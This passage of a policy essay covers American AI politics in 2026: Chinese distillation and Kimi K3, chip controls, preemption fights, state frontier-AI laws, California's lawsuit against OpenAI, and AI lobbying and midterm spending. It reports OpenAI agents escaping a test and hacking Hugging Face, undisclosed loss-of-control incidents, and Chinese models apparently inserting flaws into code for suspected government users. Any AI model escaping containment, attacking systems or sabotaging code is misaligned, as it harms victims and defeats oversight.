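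McGuire offers two signs that K3 learned from Claude. It often identifies itself as Claude when users ask, and its language resembles Fable's. The first is weak evidence, because a model can pick up the name from the large amount of Claude-written text on the internet. The dates also limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5, which the public could use for only about 18 days before K3's launch, three in June and fifteen in July. Unless Moonshot had other access, most of what it learned from Anthropic probably came from older Claude models or was used in the last stage of K3's training.

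Distillation explains only part of Chinese labs' progress. Fedasiuk, who studies competition with China at the American Enterprise Institute, credits DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a new approach to reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own methods for running swarms of agents. Stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress", he writes. McGuire is more worried about distillation, because American labs may struggle to justify spending billions on a model that others can copy for almost nothing. But he too thinks it replaces only part of the training.

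The accusations of copying are hard to reconcile with the labs' displacement argument, that customers will switch to Chinese models if rules slow American labs. If Chinese labs stay close by copying American models, a rule that slows American labs also slows Chinese ones, and fewer customers switch. A rule that limits the best models to trusted partners for a few weeks also gives Chinese labs less to copy. The more Chinese labs depend on copying, the less reason there is to worry that they will overtake American labs that slow down.

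### What Washington considered and what it adopted

Officials were considering curbs on Chinese models well before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department examined whether to put several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. This suggests that American labs' market share was not Washington's main concern, since DeepSeek was their best-known Chinese competitor.

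K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download an open-weight model. McGuire therefore proposed regulating companies instead of individuals. The Commerce Department would prohibit American businesses from buying access from Chinese labs, American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, and anyone from running those models on American chips. These rules would hardly affect hobbyists, but they would remove most of the commercial market for Chinese models, since a model as large as K3 needs a data centre.

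Others preferred to scare companies away from Chinese models. Dean Ball, who had become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote in July that there was no need to ban open-source models because agencies only had to issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). The Stack's *Concerns grow that the US might actually "ban" open AI* quotes him, as does *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The Global Times article also lists similar proposals, including a label showing a product's country of origin. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego proposed increasing the legal and reputational consequences for companies that host or deploy Chinese models.

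| Measure | What it would do | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Block American dealings with a listed lab unless the government grants a licence | Zhipu was already listed; no new listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Ban on business use or hosting | Remove Chinese models from American companies and clouds | No general ban when the House committees reported on 20 November |
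| Liability for hosts | Make cloud companies bear the risk of offering Chinese models | Proposed by outside experts |
| Procurement bans | Keep Chinese models out of government purchases | Already part of Washington's response by October |
| Official warnings | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | Joint advisory in September, House report in November |
| Support for American open models | Give customers an alternative | A bill advanced in Congress in September |
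| Controls on rented chips | Stop Chinese labs from using advanced American chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

The October entries come from Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers the bill, which would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

The chip rule was the most forceful measure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk being refused chips later. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,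 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Kratsios said Moonshot had found its GB300s in Thailand.

The rule should help the American labs a good deal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) may have to postpone its next model from November to 2027, and that Moonshot's usual six months between releases could become twelve or more. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American labs are meanwhile closing off their models. In October, Anthropic began preventing users from editing conversation records, a technique that helps extract Claude's reasoning, and put more separation between its models.

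OpenAI had asked for something like the chip rule in its 2025 submission, which proposed keeping strict controls on chips for China and possibly extending them to more kinds of chips. But the rule can be explained without the labs' lobbying. Republicans in Congress had their own reasons for wanting it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Washington also began tightening chip controls in October 2022, before any of the labs had much of a revenue lead to protect, and has continued since then with some reversals.

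### How the industry divided

In the week after K3's launch, 25 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They made another version of the displacement argument, that a clampdown would push innovation offshore and let China dominate the field.

OpenAI and Google may have defended open-weight models, a category in which their Chinese competitors lead, because both companies publish such models themselves and a rule against open weights might cover those too. OpenAI had been less tolerant of Chinese models in 2025, when it proposed that data centres in allied countries should not use Chinese models that threatened privacy or security. Its position in July 2026 may still have been consistent with Ball's advice about soft law, since a company can oppose limits on open-weight models in general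 and still want customers to be afraid of the Chinese ones.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote afterwards that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic had the clearest grievance, since the White House had said that Moonshot copied its model. Signing a letter that opposed restrictions could have made it harder for the company to ask for action against distillation.

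Nvidia's interest is simpler, because it sells chips to companies that run models of any nationality. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. The fear of China has been more of a nuisance than a help to Nvidia. During the argument over the Biden administration's chip controls, the AI Now Institute said the race with China had become a "double-edged sword" for hardware companies, which lose customers whenever Washington tightens those controls. Cloud companies that host Chinese models are in a similar position, but they may also lose foreign tenants under the November rule.

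American companies that use Chinese models have the most immediate reason to oppose a ban. The House investigation focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. They used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The investor Bill Gurley publicly argued that licensing open models would go against free-market principles, and Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, backed him. *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described Silicon Valley as "overwhelmingly" opposed to the proposed curbs.

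The opponents got most of what they wanted on access to models, and the China hawks got what they wanted on chips. The frontier labs disagreed with each other, and those that signed the letter were on the same side as Nvidia and the companies buying Chinese models to save money.

### The security case

Some people who take displacement seriously have no interest in protecting the labs' profits. The House committees compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that this equipment endangered American networks. Small rural carriers bought it anyway, because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

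McGuire worries most that Chinese models writing software for American businesses could put weaknesses into it. He cites evidence that some are more likely to do so when their users appear to be US government employees. A company could try to train this behaviour out of a downloaded model, but it could not reliably check that it had succeeded, because nobody can tell how a model will behave just by looking at its weights. The House committees add that companies can rename a model and build it into other products, so a customer may not know it is there.

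The comparison with Huawei is only partly right. A model running on an American server doesn't need to contact its developer, so Beijing could not turn it off. Replacing a model can take months, according to the committees, whereas removing Huawei's equipment took years. The committees' stronger point is that a company relying on free upgrades could be left with an old model. Chinese labs have begun to demand commercial agreements from large users, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

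The committees also warn about hacking. In September an American lab found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

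These are serious dangers, but they have little to do with market share. Criminals can download Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb uses a Chinese chatbot, and a ban in the United States would not stop them. Defenders also use Chinese models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in its response. Hacking with Chinese models is a good reason to strengthen defences, and perhaps to restrict chips. It is a reason to spare American labs from regulation only if the regulation would leave defenders with worse tools, and a scheme that gives defenders early access to new models would leave them with better ones.

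The risk of hidden flaws depends on how many American companies use Chinese models, so it belongs in the displacement test as part of *V*. Because of this risk, each lost customer harms the country more than the lab's lost revenue would imply. But the risk is not evidence that a particular safety rule would cause many customers to leave, and the House committees' findings suggest that price matters more.

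### How a rival affects the labs' leverage

The AI Now Institute argues that the race with China is a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage, lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the nation, and makes them look "too strategically important" to fail. The companies' earlier use of China as an argument supports this view. They invoked it against privacy and antitrust bills years before K3, without waiting for evidence that a Chinese model could take their customers.

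But a convenient argument can still be correct, and K3 gave this one more substance than it had in 2022. The institute's account also fits the events of 2026 less well than those of earlier years. The race did not protect Anthropic from the June export order. Sacks's warning also did not stop the administration's scheme for reviewing new models, which officials finished about two weeks later, at the start of August. Nusca reported at the time that the administration had lately favoured more intervention, which put it at odds with Sacks.

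The labs mostly got action against their Chinese competitors, through chip controls and warnings to customers. Even this help was only partly designed for them. The House committees' first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and a good free American model would take business from Claude and ChatGPT as well as from Kimi.

K3 gave the labs' customers an alternative. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that K3's existence alone put pressure on the labs' prices, valuations and case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Wall Street called K3 an "inflection point" that was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for everyone else.

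This matters in Washington too, even though the Pentagon will not replace Claude with Kimi. A lab's commercial income is its fallback in a dispute like Anthropic's. If a Chinese competitor lowers that fallback from 30 to 20 while the government's stays at 10, the lab's share of the deal drops from 60 to 55. In a deal with a foreign government, the lab's share also drops because that government can run K3 itself, which improves its own fallback.

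Rivalry with China also gives officials a reason to control the labs, as it did in the June export order. Early in Trump's second term, the AI Now Institute predicted that an administration that treated AI as a strategic national asset would want the industry to serve the state's interests more closely.

McGuire accepts that the displacement argument works on politicians. He says that while China is close behind, it will be "extremely difficult politically, and potentially unwise" to impose rules that would cost America much of its lead. He fears that a president will one day have to choose between stopping AI systems from hacking companies and keeping American supremacy. He proposes cutting Chinese labs off from American technology, so that the lead grows and Washington has time to regulate carefully.

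The controls the labs are asking for protect them from Chinese competition, but also weaken their best argument against regulation at home. If the November rule leaves Moonshot a year behind, an American developer will lose very few customers when a safety test delays its model by a month.

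## The attempt to override state AI laws

Most of the binding American rules written for frontier labs come from states. Congress can pass a law that overrides them, which is called preemption. Republican leaders and most large technology companies wanted Congress to do this in 2025. Congress refused, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models.

### Why companies want one rule and states object

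A lab builds one model for the whole country, so if fifty states set different rules, it has to satisfy all of them or keep its product out of some states. President Trump made this case in November 2025, when he called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

The cost of complying with a patchwork of state laws depends on what they require. A lab facing three different deadlines for reporting an accident can meet the shortest one everywhere. It has a serious problem only if one state requires what another forbids, and the state laws on frontier AI don't do this. They mostly copy each other, so complying with all of them takes extra lawyers, which companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford.

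How much a lab gains from preemption depends mainly on what replaces the state laws. Politicians have used "one national standard" to describe two different policies. A federal rule as strict as California's would save labs some paperwork, while a ban on state laws with no federal rule in their place would leave labs almost unregulated.

The states' main objection is that Congress might stop them from regulating AI without passing rules of its own. On 16 June 2026 more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove preemption from a new draft bill, arguing that a freeze would keep them from responding while AI was advancing quickly. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Lawmakers in Massachusetts also feared for their state's consumer protections, including data privacy laws.

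Republican opposition matters most, because preemption was a Republican project. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, Whittaker called preemption the party's biggest internal divide on technology. Republican states were writing their own rules for technology platforms, and many of their representatives in Congress were reluctant to override those rules.

### The ten-year ban

The first attempt came in May 2025, when House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's budget bill. The ban would have covered laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that make AI easier to use. It would have applied far beyond frontier labs, for example to software that screens job applicants. The proposal included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

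In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules on what a budget bill may contain. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed to shorten it to five years, but Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz voted for removal once the ban was certain to fail.

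The labs were divided. OpenAI and Google both asked the White House for a federal override in March 2025, and the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass the ten-year ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt and proposing a federal transparency standard instead. His article probably did not decide the vote, because Republicans like Blackburn had their own reasons to object, but it meant that supporters could not claim every leading lab needed the ban.

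In November 2025 Republican leaders were again looking for votes to override state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise hoped to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

### The executive order of 11 December 2025

Trump then tried to do what he could without Congress. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, had obtained a draft of his executive order on 19 November, and he signed the final version on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump relied on indirect pressure:

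- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- Two federal regulators would consider whether their existing powers already overrode some state rules.
- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress that replaced state laws with a national framework. The bill was to leave some areas to the states, including child safety.

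The order left every state law in force until a judge or Congress decided otherwise. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days. The order may have discouraged some states from passing new laws, but not Illinois. It was also politically awkward. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argued that the order defied voters in both Republican and Democratic states, from South Dakota to California.

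### The preemption bills of 2026

The next attempts offered something in exchange. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI linked this change to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. Before the announcement, he wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the administration had spent months dismissing AI's security risks and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

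On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have combined federal duties for frontier labs with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have enforced both general laws and rules on how companies offer and use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' view that such a policy can only last "if it's written by both parties".

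The line between developing a model and using it is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* uses chatbot laws as an example. A state could probably keep rules about how a company presents a chatbot to the public, but a rule that forces the company to retrain the model might count as regulating development. The forum expected the ban to most affect the laws written for frontier labs, which are SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

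Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but he also thought its preemption was broad enough to make it worse than nothing.

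The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They had narrowed the preemption enough that the consumer group Public Knowledge switched from opposing the plan to endorsing it, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the escape as a reason for the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

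The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI, must also have a licensed outside organisation judge whether its precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

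OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be in the top group, but Moonshot, whose revenue is much smaller, would not. That lets the labs use the displacement argument. The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so if training becomes much cheaper, a small company could build a dangerous model without being subject to the rules.

Senators were meanwhile working on a stricter plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal by Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would override state AI laws. It would require developers by law to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

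Neither plan has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action on the House bill between its referral to committee on 23 July and early September, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The morning after the November elections, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the incoming Democratic majorities would pass a stronger bill within months, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That was a guess made before all the votes were in, and Trump would still have to sign the bill. But the debate had already moved a long way from the ten-year ban of 2025, when the industry's allies wanted to remove state rules without replacing them. By the autumn of 2026, getting a federal override meant accepting federal power to stop a model's release.

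### What the states enacted

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definitions. They cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on large developers, which California and New York define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

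| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Never became law |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | – |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
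| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Every six months, starting within a year |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |

The Future of Privacy Forum is the main source for the deadlines and fines. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 article from Morrison Foerster, is the source for the Illinois audit requirement, the first in any state.

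None of these fines would trouble a leading lab, since OpenAI earns $1 million about every ten minutes. The laws work mainly by making labs publish their promises, so that employees, journalists and prosecutors can compare those promises with what the labs do. SB 53 and SB 315 also protect employees who report dangers. The audits in Illinois could be the most demanding part of the three laws, because an outsider will check whether the lab follows its own plan.

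### How the bills became milder

California's first attempt, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, was much tougher. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

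Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. But he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that Lindblom's mechanism may have influenced him too.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. The new law has no general duty to prevent harm and no shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Technology companies had opposed audits in other bills as too burdensome. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat labs that met certain federal or European standards as complying with California's rules. It got part of what it asked for, because SB 53 lets California accept some federal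 incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill would also have barred labs from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical breaches would endanger smaller companies. Other technology firms and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on replacing much of the text with language from California's law. The agreed version cut the fines by 90% and dropped the ban on unsafe releases, but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an oversight office.

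Hochul's changes are probably the industry's clearest success in these fights, but banks and drug makers regularly have this kind of success with governors. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic threatened to withdraw its models from New York, and Hochul had an easy compromise available, since every large lab already had to comply with SB 53.

### What each lab asked for and what it got

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
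|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favour | Vetoed |
| Ten-year ban on state laws (2025) | Had asked for a federal override | Opposed | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Sought credit for meeting federal or European standards | Endorsed before the final vote | Signed without audits |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Supported the signed version | Criticised the first version, supported the signed one | Signed after large cuts |

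On these four measures, the results were closer to what Anthropic wanted than to what OpenAI wanted. Anthropic asked for things that legislators already wanted to do, so this doesn't mean it had more influence. SB 53 mostly required Anthropic to keep doing what it already did, since the company had voluntarily published a safety plan in 2023. OpenAI and Google had published similar plans, so the law required little new from them either. The two companies lost more in Washington, where they wanted to be free of state rules but got neither the ban nor a federal law.

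Under the bargaining model, the labs' joint dominance should matter most in fights over general rules. It mattered somewhat in California and New York, where governors worried about a valuable industry and removed the parts of each bill that the industry disliked most. But Newsom and Hochul both eventually signed bills. This fits Hacker and Pierson's view that fear of losing investment can rule out a policy without determining what replaces it. The concessions also didn't last, because Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped.

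A threat to leave a state would have had little force anyway. Unlike an employer in Lindblom's theory, who can avoid a state's wage laws by moving a factory, a lab cannot avoid rules on its product by moving its offices. New York and Illinois regulate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google even though all three are based in California. To escape a state's law, a lab would have to stop selling there, which would hurt the lab and send its customers to competitors.

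In Congress, the ban's supporters needed votes from politicians whose states would lose power. The labs had no way to compensate these politicians, and the labs' technical lead did not help, because no senator believed the country would lose ChatGPT if states kept their AI laws. Both sides later took the dispute into the midterm elections, and people and companies in the AI industry funded each side.

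### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, one of the most valuable companies in the state. The suit mainly concerns the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

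Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

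The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI told the state. Bonta's office, which served a subpoena on 30 September, says OpenAI responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general. If Bonta's description is accurate, OpenAI limited what a regulator could do by withholding information. A lawsuit partly removes that advantage, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents.

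Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled and there were a million of them. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order about how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the fines, since it might slow the development of every new model.

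Fear of losing OpenAI evidently did not stop California from suing. OpenAI had already partly given up the threat of leaving. When Bonta allowed it to restructure as a more conventional company in October 2025, Sam Altman wrote that he had assured Bonta it would not threaten to leave the state if sued. Bonta's suit was also a different kind of decision from Newsom's caution in 2024, because a new law affects a whole industry, including companies that have done nothing wrong, whereas Bonta could point to one company and a break-in it had admitted.

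The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which apply to any business. The June federal draft would have left such general laws in place, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case even if Congress had passed the draft. Under a federal override like this, state attorneys general could still sue a lab whose agents break into another company.

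## Lobbying and the 2026 midterm elections

Lobbying and campaign money are forms of instrumental power, which any rich enough company can buy. People and companies in AI spent far more on lobbying and elections in 2026 than before. Their lobbying budgets are still smaller than those of the older technology companies, and their election money had little visible effect in November.

### Federal lobbying

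Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. The campaign group Issue One compiles the filings, and Tech Oversight, another critic of the industry, republished Issue One's figures for the first quarter.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $4.1 million | $5.3 million |
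| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO seems to count more spending than Issue One does. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million, so the trend is more reliable than the dollar totals.

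These are small sums by Washington's standards. POGO estimates that the three companies have spent about $37 million on lobbying since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts reported spending by all organisations at $5.33 billion in 2025 alone. At that rate, the three companies account for less than half a percent of federal lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company. Meta is not one of the three leading labs, which suggests that lobbying budgets don't depend on who has the best AI.

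A big budget isn't a reliable sign of influence either. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters in the table. In the second, its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, and met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Commerce Department put two of Anthropic's models under an export order that same quarter. Companies often lobby hardest when they are in trouble. They also lobby routinely, since firms in every sector "want to have friends in Washington", as Issue One's Michael Beckel told Fortune (2026).

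### The two super PAC networks

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from companies, unions and individuals and spend them to support or oppose candidates. It must disclose its donors, and it may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with a campaign. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can also do some campaigning, and usually doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave their own money, so the network is linked to OpenAI but is not its political arm.

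Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, wants stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, founded it. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. This condition probably matters less than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for educational work leaves the nonprofit more of its other money for elections. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the affiliated super PACs, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

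| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by late June 2026 | Over $100 million | Over $80 million |
| Record in the primaries by the summer | 25 of 28 backed candidates had won, one had lost and two were waiting for their elections | Only Bores had lost, in 11 races |
| Record in November | Lost three competitive races and won mostly in safe seats | Its Democrats won, its Republicans mostly lost |

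The fundraising totals come from two Axios reports, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The primary records come from an article on Rep. Lieu's office website.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute to the groups competing over AI regulation, counts $27.9 million in super PAC money from the side that wants light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more. The larger figure includes two groups that attack the industry more broadly and draw money from teachers' unions, Democratic donors and AI companies' own employees. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this is wrong for super PACs.

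Both networks' television and digital ads "largely avoided" the subject of AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that praised Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The closest it came to mentioning AI was a line about technology investment to "defeat China". The people who paid for such ads presumably doubted that an argument for light regulation would win votes. A candidate who wins this way may feel grateful to the industry, but can't claim that voters endorsed its views.

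### The race Alex Bores lost

Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future targeted him early. It had spent $1.1 million attacking him by 19 February, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the vote on 23 June, spending against him had reached about $8 million, and groups that favour AI regulation had spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). The two networks alone put $21.3 million into this race, out of $50.7 million in all primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

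Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39.1%. Lasher was the chosen successor of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Together with the $8 million Leading the Future spent attacking Bores, that nearly matched the $19 million spent supporting him. With a margin of four points, the attack ads, Nadler's support or Bloomberg's money could each have decided the result.

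Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future helped replace one supporter of regulation with another, and the group did not celebrate the result.

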